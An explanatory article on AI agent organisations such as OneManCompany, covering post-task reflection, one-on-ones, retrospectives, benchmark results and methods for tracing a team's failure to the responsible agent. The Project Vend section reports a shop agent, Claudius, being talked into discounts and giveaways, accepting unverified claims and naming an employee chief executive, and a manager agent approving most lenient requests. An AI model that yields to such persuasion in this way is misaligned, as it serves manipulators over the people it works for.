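# Reflection, retrospectives and performance reviews as ways for AI agent organisations to improve themselves

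## AI agent organisations and what they can change about themselves

An AI agent organisation is a lasting group of AI agents with roles, rules for working together, and procedures for adding, assessing and removing members. Its designers borrow practices from ordinary companies, so agents have managers, review finished projects together, and face periodic performance reviews that can lead to their replacement. The designers hope that a group that learns from its own projects will do later ones better, without anyone retraining the underlying language models. So far, researchers have mostly tested parts of this idea separately.

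### From one agent to a company

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and stored notes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. The model only produces outputs. Software called the harness turns those outputs into actions, such as editing a file, and feeds the outcome back to the model. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. People or other agents can therefore rewrite the instructions and notes that the model reads without changing the model.

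A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, gives MetaGPT and ChatDev as early examples. MetaGPT arranges software-development agents as an assembly line that follows written procedures, and ChatDev passes work along a chain of conversations between design, coding and testing roles. Newer systems such as Puppeteer choose which agent acts next while the task is under way.

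A team of AI agents does not reliably do better work than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding prompts, tools and computing budget equal. On financial analysis, where the work splits into parts, a team with a central coordinator beat the single agent by 80.8%. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Coordination uses up part of a fixed computing budget, and agents have to share what they know in compressed messages. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance.

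Most teams of AI agents exist for only one task. A planning agent splits up a goal, creates helpers for the parts, and discards them at the end, so the team has no backlog and no history to learn from. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn such a team into an organisation. In its simulated online retailer, each agent holds one role for the whole run, and the roles exist before any particular piece of work does. All the agents read the same business data, but each role may propose different decisions, and a chief executive agent approves or rejects each proposal. Of the 30,248 items of work in the company's records, 58% had carried over from the week before and only 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week.

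Companies of this kind are still mostly research systems. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that businesses had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents.

### OneManCompany

OneManCompany, an open-source framework released in April 2026, takes the company analogy unusually far. In *From Skills to Talent*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) define an AI organisation as a self-governing system of varied agents with structured coordination, managed lifecycles and improvement through experience. The only human is the chief executive. The software comes with four agent managers: a human resources (HR) manager, an executive assistant, a chief operating officer and a chief sales officer. All other agents are recruited. When a project needs a skill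 the company lacks, the HR agent searches an online market of ready-made agents and ranks the candidates, and the human chooses. Each recruit is a package of instructions, tools and working principles that can run on several kinds of underlying software, so one team can mix models from different makers.

The corporate vocabulary is partly a joke. In *OneManCompany*, an essay on the project, Yu calls it deliberate self-mockery. Yu hopes that users will treat the system as a playground and find a better form of organisation than the one it copies.

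One demonstration in the paper shows how work moves through the company. In a single prompt, the human asked for a team to write and email an article about the week's most popular AI agent projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The executive assistant split the request into two phases. The HR agent found candidates, and the human chose a researcher and a writer that ran on different companies' models. The chief operating officer then built a tree of tasks, the researcher collected links, and the writer wrote and emailed the article. The job took under ten minutes and cost about $4.48.

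A worker that finishes a task can only mark it as completed. The task becomes accepted when a supervising agent reviews and approves the result, and every task that depends on it waits until then. If the supervisor rejects the result, the system breaks that part of the project down again in a new way. By default, the matter goes to a higher manager after three rounds of review, and a task fails if it runs for more than an hour.

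Some evidence suggests that this review gate could help. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, but by 4.4 in teams where a central coordinator checked results before combining them. Those experiments did not include OneManCompany, though, and its supervisors are usually language models too, which can approve bad work.

### What can change while the model stays fixed

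Researchers commonly sort self-improving agents by the part that changes. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) also includes prompts and the way agents communicate, while *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) also sorts agents by when the change takes place. OneManCompany changes four things around the model and leaves the model itself unchanged.

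The smallest of these is an agent's working principles, the written guidance that it carries from task to task. OneManCompany keeps them in a text file and gives the model the file for every task. A typical entry, adapted from OneManCompany's *1-on-1 Coaching* page, would be an instruction to add error handling to network calls and log the details before retrying. The same page's claim of "a permanent behavioral change" is too strong. The text stays in place until someone edits it, but the model may misread it or fail to follow it.

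A standing rule, also called a standard operating procedure, applies to the whole team in later projects. One example from Yu and colleagues requires the team to review the agreed interface between a program's front end and its server before connecting them. The software adds such rules to the instructions of the agents they concern.

The company can also change its membership. It recruits agents when it lacks a skill and removes those that keep failing their reviews. In a human firm, the prospect of dismissal is supposed to improve people's work. Reid and colleagues argue that this deterrent does not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. If they are right, replacing an agent helps only when the new one does the job better. It may not, because agents made from the same specification can repeat the same flaw.

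The last item is the division of work: how finely to split a project, and who gets each piece. A supervising agent decides this and can revise it halfway through. Yu and colleagues write the improvement from one round of a project to the next as

πₖ₊₁ = Π(Tₖ, πₖ, Hₖ)

Here π is the supervisor's way of turning a project into assigned tasks, T is the task tree from round k, and H is the history of results, costs and review verdicts. No training takes place, although the notation looks like reinforcement learning. Π stands for adding the accumulated history, updated worker profiles and revised standing rules to what the supervisor reads.

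All four kinds of change can go through the same loop, in which someone proposes a change, gathers evidence about it, judges it, keeps or drops it, and records the outcome for later work to use. Another demonstration, in which OneManCompany's agents built a fighting game, nearly completes the loop. A human tester found that the animation frames displayed wrongly because nobody had cut the sheets of drawings into separate images. The chief operating officer and the executive assistant decided to give the art agent a new skill for slicing the sheets with a program. The art agent reprocessed the drawings, the frames came out clean, and the game went back to the tester. Yu and colleagues report no test of the new skill on any other project.

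That round began with a complaint from outside the team, and much depends on whether such evidence is available. An outside check is evidence about results that the agents being judged did not write and cannot alter. Zeng and colleagues built one into MiniCorp. Its agents may set a price or an advertising budget, but the simulated market computes demand and profit. Each decision takes effect only in the following week, so no agent can see a result and then rewrite the choice that led to it. In OneManCompany, by contrast, much of the evidence comes from the agents' own accounts and their supervisors' verdicts.

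Three practices put the loop to work there:

- **Individual reflection and one-on-ones.** In post-task reflection an agent reviews the record of its own work and adds a summary to a log for later use. In a one-on-one the human chief executive gives one agent feedback, and the agent revises its working principles to match.
- **Retrospectives.** After a project the chief operating officer collects a self-assessment from each agent and sets it beside figures such as the number of retries. The results are feedback for individual agents and standing rules for the team.
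- **Performance reviews.** Every three projects the HR agent assesses each agent that took part, and repeated failure leads to an improvement plan and then removal. OneManCompany's documentation names quality of work, reliability, collaboration and growth as the criteria, and agents that do well can win promotion.

### The benchmark result

Yu and colleagues tested the system on PRDBench, a set of 50 Python software projects from 20 fields. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*. For each project, the system under test receives a requirements document of about 105 lines and writes the program from scratch. The benchmark has 1,258 checks in total, most of which run the program with preset commands and compare its output with the expected output. Yu and colleagues used the mode in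 which a system receives the document once and gets no outside feedback.

| System | Main models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OneManCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84.67% |
| Minimal agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.19% |
| Minimal agent | GPT-5.2 | 62.49% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 62.09% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.65% |

OneManCompany beat the best of the twelve baselines by 15.48 percentage points. The 50 projects cost $345.59, or about $6.91 each, but Yu and colleagues had no dollar costs for the baselines to compare. They describe the score as the percentage of tasks completed, but 84.67% of 50 is not a whole number. Fu and colleagues report average pass rates for the baselines, and OneManCompany's score is most likely also an average pass rate rather than the share of programs that worked perfectly.

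It is hard to say how much of the lead comes from the organisation, because the models differ. OneManCompany's three recruits (an engineer, an architect and a code reviewer) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the one in the best baseline. Fu and colleagues found that the underlying model largely determines the best result that one-shot development can reach. Yu and colleagues did not include the obvious comparison, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 alone. The surrounding software matters too, since the minimal agent and Claude Code scored more than 12 points apart when both used Sonnet 4.5.

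OneManCompany could also review and redo work before handing it in. When Fu and colleagues gave Claude Code one round of feedback from the benchmark's own judge, its score rose from 56.65% to 70.25%. OneManCompany had no access to that judge, and a second try doesn't always help. The minimal agent with Sonnet 4.5 fell to 56.40% after the same feedback process. Still, some of OneManCompany's lead may come from using more computation on each project. Kim and colleagues saw little benefit from extra agents on tasks where one agent already does well, but they held the amount of computation equal, unlike the PRDBench comparison.

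Yu and colleagues credit three features: the task tree that changes during a project, the review gate, and the freedom to mix agents of different kinds. They do not credit reflection, retrospectives or performance reviews, which may not have been in use. The published procedure for carrying out a task does end with a reflection step. The HR agent recruited the three workers "at the outset of the first PRD project", which suggests that one company worked through all 50 projects, enough for 16 rounds of performance review if every practice had been on. But Yu and colleagues do not state, in the paper or its appendices, whether any retrospective or review took place during the benchmark, or whether notes and standing rules passed from one project to the next.

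How to read the score depends on whether lessons carried over between projects. If they did, the later projects had help that the baselines lacked, and the next step would be to check whether scores rose from the first project to the last, but Yu and colleagues give no scores by project. If each project started afresh, the benchmark provides no evidence about learning across projects.

An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed, could separate the effects of the practices from those of everything else. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the practices are "not yet quantitatively ablated", and say that isolating each one's effect would take long-running studies across many projects.

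## Individual reflection and one-on-ones

Researchers have tested several forms of self-review by AI agents. The evidence on one-on-ones is indirect and comes from studies of human feedback and from a small shop where one AI agent managed another.

### From a finished task to the next one

In post-task reflection, the agent's language model reads a record of the decisions the agent made, the tools it used and the obstacles it met. The model then writes a summary, which the software adds to the agent's progress log. Over many tasks, the model can condense the lessons in this log into revised working principles. When the next task arrives, the software assembles the text that the model will read. In Yu and colleagues' algorithm for OneManCompany, this text combines the agent's role, working principles, guidance notes and stored memories.

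In the same algorithm, an agent reflects before its supervisor's review, so it may write down a lesson from work that the supervisor then rejects. The agent can learn the reasons later, for instance through the project retrospective, but it bases the first version of the lesson on its own view of how the task went.

A reflection prompt can require more than a summary. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, asked their model for one decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if it was wrong, and a concrete sign that the lesson applies again. They also warned the model that a passing test does not prove every decision right. In one of their examples, an agent repaired a testing tool that left old data behind whenever a test failed, which then broke later tests. The repair passed all 70 tests.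 In its reflection, the agent singled out the decision to clear the data as soon as an error occurs, because the tool's usual clean-up step does not run then. That lesson is more useful to a programmer working on the tool than general advice such as "check the code carefully".

### What a manager can add

After a one-on-one, the agent compares what it did with what the chief executive expected and revises its working principles to close the gap. OneManCompany's users can package a successful agent with its refined profile and offer it to others on the agent market, so the revised principles can also be used outside the company.

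Individual reflection and one-on-ones both produce text that the agent reads later, but they draw on different information. Suppose an agent compiles a monthly sales report for a client. The import fails because the client's spreadsheet uses commas as decimal points, so the agent fixes the numbers and sends the report. In its reflection, it might write, "Check the decimal format before importing this client's data." This is a sound lesson about a problem the manager would probably never have noticed. The client then phones the manager to complain that the report compares each month with the month before, when the client's board wants a comparison with the same month last year. The agent had no access to the call and couldn't learn what the board wanted from its own record, but the manager could tell it in one sentence.

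Reflection can still be worth doing, because a model does not use everything in its context while it works. On a second reading, the agent may notice a pattern it missed. But rereading adds no facts beyond those in the record and the model's training. The agent has evidence to work with if the record includes a failed test or a customer's reply, but if the record holds only the agent's opinion that the work went well, the reflection can be no better than the agent's judgement of its own work.

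OneManCompany's one-on-ones, like its other practices for improvement, have had no direct test.

### Reflexion and a mixed record

Giving an agent its own written reviews goes back to Reflexion, a method Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. Light and colleagues describe Reflexion as adding feedback from one attempt to the context for later ones, without changing the model's weights. Later methods such as ExpeL reuse experience across different tasks, as OneManCompany's progress log is meant to do.

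Reflexion does not help every model. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on household chores in a simulated home, simulated science experiments, and general questions that require tools. The baseline was ReAct, an agent that reasons, acts and observes but has no procedure for recovering from mistakes. The other methods were Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, and the paper's new method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, which can undo actions as well as reflect on them. All the methods had the same interaction budget. The table gives average success rates across the three benchmarks for three underlying models.

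| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no recovery procedure) | 39.20% | 62.86% | 71.91% |
| Self-Refine | 34.19% | 55.71% | 71.54% |
| Reflexion | 43.91% | 58.06% | 73.50% |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | 47.00% | 69.43% | 76.54% |

Reflexion raised the average score by 4.7 percentage points with the weakest model and 1.6 with the strongest. With DeepSeek-V3 it lowered the average by 4.8 points and did worse than ReAct on all three benchmarks. Self-Refine did worse than ReAct with every model. A company that mixes models from different makers, as OneManCompany can, would have to check whether reflection helps each model.

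Yu, Yao and colleagues give one likely reason for the weak results. A reflection changes what the agent reads, but it cannot undo the agent's earlier actions. If an agent in a simulated laboratory pours its only sample into the wrong beaker, a note about choosing beakers more carefully will not bring the sample back. The agent's context also still contains observations from the failed attempt, which may contradict the new advice.

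### Undoing actions and keeping the lesson

Rollback-Induced Reflection deals with both problems during the task. Before each action, the system saves a checkpoint of the environment's state and the agent's recent history. A reviewer, which runs on the same model as the agent, examines the work from time to time and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, a selector finds the stretch of work that probably caused the trouble, then chooses the latest checkpoint from which the agent can recover, so that as little good work as possible is lost. The system restores that checkpoint and keeps a written memory of what the agent learned.

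The memory has to separate lasting facts from facts about the abandoned attempt. After the system goes back to a checkpoint, "The blue beaker contains acid" may still be true, but "The sample is in the blue beaker" is now false and would mislead the agent if a note repeated it. The memory therefore holds the goal, knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure under the conditions at the time. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the restored checkpoint supplies.

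Yu, Yao and colleagues tested the method's components on the science benchmark, using DeepSeek-V3. Their percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 271 tasks, and the table includes those counts.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved | Reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 67.89% | 184 | none |
| Undoing actions only | 69.37% | 188 | 7.81 |
| Reflection only | 70.48% | 191 | 7.25 |
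| Both, with reviews only when the agent asks | 73.43% | 199 | 3.68 |
| Both, with reviews only on a fixed schedule | 74.54% | 202 | 6.05 |
| Both, with reviews only on an adaptive schedule | 72.32% | 196 | 6.13 |
| Both, on request and on a fixed schedule | 69.00% | 187 | 7.79 |
| Both, on request and on an adaptive schedule (full method) | 76.75% | 208 | 7.08 |

Reflection alone solved seven more tasks than ReAct, and undoing alone solved four more. Both gains could easily be due to chance, since a score near 70% on 271 tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The full method solved 24 more tasks than ReAct, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This fits the idea that reflection helps an agent avoid repeating a mistake after undoing it, while undoing removes damage that reflection alone would leave in place.

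The adaptive schedule sets the number of steps until the next review by a simple rule:

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

Here ρ is the reviewer's rating of how urgently the work needs another look, from 0 to 1. With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, the next review comes after four steps if the rating is 1, six if it is 0.5, and eight if it is 0. When agents could also ask for reviews, they solved 21 more tasks on this schedule than on a fixed one, with fewer reviews. Yu, Yao and colleagues conclude that timing interventions well matters more than intervening more often.

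The results support only part of that conclusion. More reviews did not guarantee more successes, since the version that reviewed only when the agent asked used about half as many reviews as the fixed combined schedule and solved twelve more tasks. The case for adaptive timing is weaker. When reviews happened only on a schedule, the fixed version solved 202 tasks and the adaptive one solved 196.

These results carry over only partly to post-task reflection. Rollback-Induced Reflection works within a single task, while the task can still be saved, whereas OneManCompany's agents write their reflections after the work is over, to do better on a different task. Also, a company can restore an earlier version of a file, but many business actions, such as emailing a client, can't be undone.

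### Training a model on its own retrospections

Light and colleagues trained a model on its own reflections instead of giving it written notes. They had Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, attempt coding problems and then write several explanations, or retrospections, of each attempt. They then trained the model to predict the words of those retrospections. The training did not directly reward or imitate the actions in the attempts. The model received no stored notes when it tried new problems, so any lesson had to reach later work through the changed weights. OneManCompany, by contrast, keeps its lessons in text that a person can read and edit.

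Before training on retrospections, the model solved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public Python projects. After 20 rounds of training, it solved 49.2%. Light and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards attempts that do better than others on the same problem. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 rounds and took much more training time.

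They then withheld the final verdict, so the model wrote its retrospections without knowing whether its solution had passed the official tests. It again solved exactly 246 of 500 problems. However, the record still contained the results of every test that the model had run while working. Those results came from running the code, so they carried real information about whether it worked, but they were not a full outside check because the model itself chose what to test. The experiment therefore does not show how well reflection works when the record contains no evidence about the result.

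The model learned very little from failure alone. Light and colleagues picked individual problems that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts, and trained a separate copy on each. After 40 rounds, the success rate reached 1.75% on one such problem and 3.29% on another. A method that compares successes with failures would have learned less from these attempts, since it would have had no successes to compare. But a manager who could explain the missing step might save the agent a lot of practice.

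The reflection question also changed how the model later worked. In one version, the model was asked how the agent could have been faster at a task it had solved. After about ten rounds, the model's attempts used 11.7% less text and 13.1% fewer turns than under the ordinary prompt, but its success rate on the training problems was slightly lower, at 58.4% against 61.6%.

In another experiment, Light and colleagues gave extra weight to particular parts of the retrospections during a single round of training. Compared with equal weighting, the success rate rose by 3.6 percentage points with extra weight on evidence, 3.8 points with extra weight on task-specific corrections, and 3.1 points with extra weight on reusable lessons. The standard errors were a little over 2 points and the test used the training problems, so this is at most a hint that a reflection should keep the evidence for a lesson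 along with the lesson.

### What research on human feedback suggests

One-on-ones come from human management, where researchers have much more evidence, though it is less favourable to feedback than many managers would expect. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons covering 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons.

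Kluger and DeNisi offered an explanation in *Feedback Interventions*, their 1998 summary of the work. People can attend to only so much at once, and feedback changes what they attend to. Feedback that draws attention to the person, whether through praise or harsh criticism, tends to help less than feedback about the task, because it can use up mental effort that the task needs and provoke emotions that get in the way. Feedback worked better when people already had clear goals. It worked worse when the task was complex or unfamiliar, which may be when people need it most.

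Later research puts more weight on the information that feedback contains. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of feedback in education. The average effect, excluding extreme values, was 0.48 standard deviations, and 17% of all effects were negative. Rewards and punishments, which carry little information, had an effect of 0.24. Telling students what was right or wrong and giving the correct answer had an effect of 0.46. The effect was 0.99 when feedback also helped students monitor and direct their own work, though that figure comes from only 42 results.

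Emma Heine, Jeroen Stouten and Robert Liden reviewed 173 workplace studies. According to UIC Business' *How Effective Leaders Use Feedback to Drive Performance*, they found that positive feedback reliably improved performance, while negative feedback helped only when employees trusted the manager and knew what the manager expected. Kluger and DeNisi, however, had found no average difference in effect between positive and negative feedback. Poor reporting may explain some of the disagreement, since more than half of the studies in the field do not specify whether the feedback was positive or negative, according to Macquarie University's *Your annual review isn't helping* (2026).

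Only some of this is likely to apply to agents. The human explanations depend on motivation, emotion and a relationship between two people, and a language model reading a file of instructions may not respond in the same way. The finding about information is more likely to apply because it does not depend on feelings. The sales-report agent cannot act on "be more careful", but it knows exactly what to change if the feedback is "this client's board compares each month with the same month last year". Clear goals should help for the same reason, since the agent has to compare what the manager expected with what it did. Organisations should also follow Kluger and DeNisi's advice to test whether their feedback works before relying on it.

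Agents may differ most from people in trust. An employee who distrusts a manager may ignore good criticism, while an agent may accept bad criticism too easily.

### A shop where one agent managed another

The closest practical example is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes a small office shop that an agent named Claudius ran for the company's staff. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set goals such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report back to it in a chat channel. Seymour Cash also ruled on individual requests, so the arrangement was closer to constant supervision than to an occasional one-on-one.

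After Seymour Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. These figures overstate how well it managed the shop. Claudius often asked to treat customers leniently, and Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop's improvement "may have been in spite of the CEO".

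Anthropic attributes the weak management to both agents running on the same underlying model. Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, so it could not reliably catch Claudius's mistakes. In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic does not report whether either agent remembered the lesson for later deals.

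A set procedure helped Claudius more than its manager, Seymour Cash, did. Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. The prompt specified what to do and when, unlike messages from Seymour Cash such as "execute with discipline".

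Because this was not a controlled experiment, the shop's improvement cannot show what a manager agent would contribute. During the same period, Anthropic also gave Claudius newer models, better tools and revised instructions, and the staff grew tired of pressing it for bargains. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, now runs whole shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. This shows that such businesses can operate, but not what the lead agent's supervision adds.

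### Agreeing too readily and applying a remark too widely

Claudius often seemed to agree too easily. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the manager agent, one employee told Claudius that an entire part of the company had chosen "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After more persuasion, it announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in. According to To Vima, journalists also persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock and staged a "boardroom coup" against the manager agent, Seymour Cash. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

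OneManCompany reserves one-on-ones for the human chief executive, so a stranger cannot simply claim to be the boss in that channel. But the executive can still be wrong. If an agent rewrites its working principles to match every remark, a mistaken remark becomes an instruction for all its later tasks. An agent with access to the record should at least be able to point out when the feedback contradicts it.

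A correct remark can also do harm if the agent applies it too widely. After the complaint about the sales report, the agent might write "Always compare sales with the same month last year." That would be wrong for another client that opened in the spring and has no sales from last year. A better principle would name the client and the reason. Light and colleagues' prompt sets this kind of limit by requiring a concrete sign that a lesson applies, and Rollback-Induced Reflection records the conditions under which an attempt failed. Neither study tested whether agents apply a manager's remark too widely.

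A simple experiment could test how an agent handles a manager's remarks. Researchers could give the agent a remark that holds for one client, then measure its work for that client and for others where the remark does not fit. They could also give it a false remark and count how often it checks the record before changing its principles. Without such results, the case for one-on-ones rests mostly on the information a manager can supply, and the risk from misleading remarks grows as each revision becomes part of the text the agent starts from next time.

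## Tracing a team's failure to its cause

Failure attribution means working out which agent and which step caused a team's failure. A team has to do this before it can decide whose notes to change, whereas an agent that fails while working alone can record the lesson in its own notes. Blaming the wrong agent means rewriting sound instructions and leaving the faulty ones in place for the next project.

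Better diagnoses can lead to more useful lessons. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fed its system's diagnoses of failed runs into Trace2Skill, a method that condenses records of past work into written skills. Accuracy on test tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with the resulting skills than with those Trace2Skill ordinarily produces.

### A late symptom of an early mistake

Suppose five agents are building the checkout page of an online shop, and their budget allows five steps.

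| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architect | Writes the agreed interface: the server sends prices in cents |
| 2 | Front-end engineer | Builds a page that divides each price by 100 to show dollars |
| 3 | Server engineer | Changes the server so that it sends prices in dollars |
| 4 | Code reviewer | Approves the change without checking it against the interface |
| 5 | Tester | Reports that a $20 shirt costs 20 cents |

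The tester reported the error and the front-end engineer's page displayed it, but neither agent caused it. A hasty reviewer might tell the front-end engineer to stop dividing prices by 100, which would fix this page but break the next one whose server sends cents. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, distinguishes between a fault's origin, the point where it takes effect, the first visible deviation and the later symptoms. Here the origin is step 3, and nobody saw a symptom until step 5.

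Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put the task in formal terms. Given the record of a failed run, an attribution method must name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep every earlier step, and let the later steps adjust. Call the altered run τ′. The mistake was decisive if

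Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one is treated as the cause. In the checkout example, either a correct action at step 3 or a careful review at step 4 would have saved the project, so the failure is attributed to the server engineer at step 3.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. After step 3, the reviewer could still have rejected the change, leaving one step to reverse it. After the approval at step 4, there was no time for a repair, so the reviewer is responsible under this definition. In general, an agent is responsible if it misses a mistake it was supposed to catch.

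Both diagnoses are useful, and a team might sensibly revise the principles of both agents. But a benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark one diagnosis wrong, so some of the answers counted as errors in the scores below may be defensible readings of the record.

### How accurate attribution has become

This work is slow for people. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failure records produced by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling it, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Chen and colleagues later built TraceElephant, with 220 failure records that include everything each agent read as well as what it wrote. The table shows how often automated methods have matched the experts' labels. For Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers plant the errors, it shows how often the methods have matched the known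 error.

| Benchmark and date of test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best early results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, April 2026 | An agent that searches the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, April 2026 | The same, with partial reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, October 2026 | One model reads everything at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, October 2026 | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
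| Who&When Pro, October 2026 | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer models alone seem to have made little difference. When Deng and colleagues had a 2026 model read each Who&When record in one go, it found the exact step barely more often than the best method of 2025, although the two studies' test conditions may differ. It came within three steps of the right one in 68.5% of records, which would help a person who then checks the surrounding steps, but an automatic procedure that edits an agent's instructions needs more precision.

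DeFA, run on the same model, gets its precision by tracing how information moved between steps. It first links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. Then it marks suspicious steps, traces their effects forward and their sources backward, and checks which correction would have turned failure into success. In one record, a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, as the human experts had.

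The quality of the record matters as much as the method. When Chen and colleagues withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone. In the checkout example, a reviewer would need to know whether the server engineer received the agreed interface. If not, the lesson is for whoever should have sent it.

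Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In records from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs a fixed team of specialists, Chen and colleagues' method found the step containing the mistake in 52% of cases when it came in the last third of the run, but in 8% when it came in the first third. This may be because a bad plan can look reasonable until the work that depends on it fails.

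Identifying the agent that caused a failure is also easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading whole records from the hand-built system in Who&When, named the right agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%. A manager relying on these diagnoses would often hold a one-on-one with the agent responsible but discuss a step that didn't cause the failure.

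High scores can also mislead. Deng and colleagues' 80.3% on Who&When Pro covers 300 records, of which only 89 counted towards the agent score. The rest came largely from systems with a single agent, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves such records out of its own tests because attribution on them is nearly solved. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that, in its records of customer-service agents, a rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the labelling convention treated giving up as the decisive step. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, so a review that has to name one will sometimes blame a step that wasn't decisive.

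### One reader, separate readers or an exchange

Most attribution methods give the whole record to one model. In *Evolve as a Team*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with two ways of dividing the work, as part of designing Meta-Team, a system for improving agent teams. They tested all three approaches on all 220 TraceElephant records, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each.

- **One reader:** a single analyst reads the full record and names an agent and a step.
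- **Separate readers:** each analyst reads one agent's part of the record and states whether that agent made the mistake, at which step, and how confident it is. The most confident admission wins. If no analyst admits a mistake, the blame falls on the agent whose analyst denied it least confidently.
- **Exchange:** each analyst reads one agent's part, posts a short summary, reads the others' summaries and checks its own part again. The analysts then vote.

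Hao and colleagues show the accuracies in a bar chart and describe their order in the text. They split the records by length at 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Length of record | Most accurate | Second | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 tokens (106 records) | Exchange | One reader | Separate readers |
| Above 128,000 tokens (114 records) | Exchange | Separate readers | One reader |

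The single reader's accuracy dropped sharply on the long records, even though every record fitted within the model's million-token context window. The separate readers each had less to read, but none could see how one agent's output had misled another.

The voting rule in the exchange scheme gives extra weight to dissent backed by evidence. Each vote has the weight

w = c(1 + r)

where c is the analyst's confidence, from 0 to 1, and r is 1 if the analyst disagrees with the group's verdict and supports this with evidence from its own part of the record. Otherwise r is 0. Suppose two analysts blame the front-end engineer with confidence 0.6 each, for a total of 1.2. A third has found the changed price format in the server engineer's record and blames that agent with confidence 0.7. Its vote counts as 1.4, and the server engineer takes the blame.

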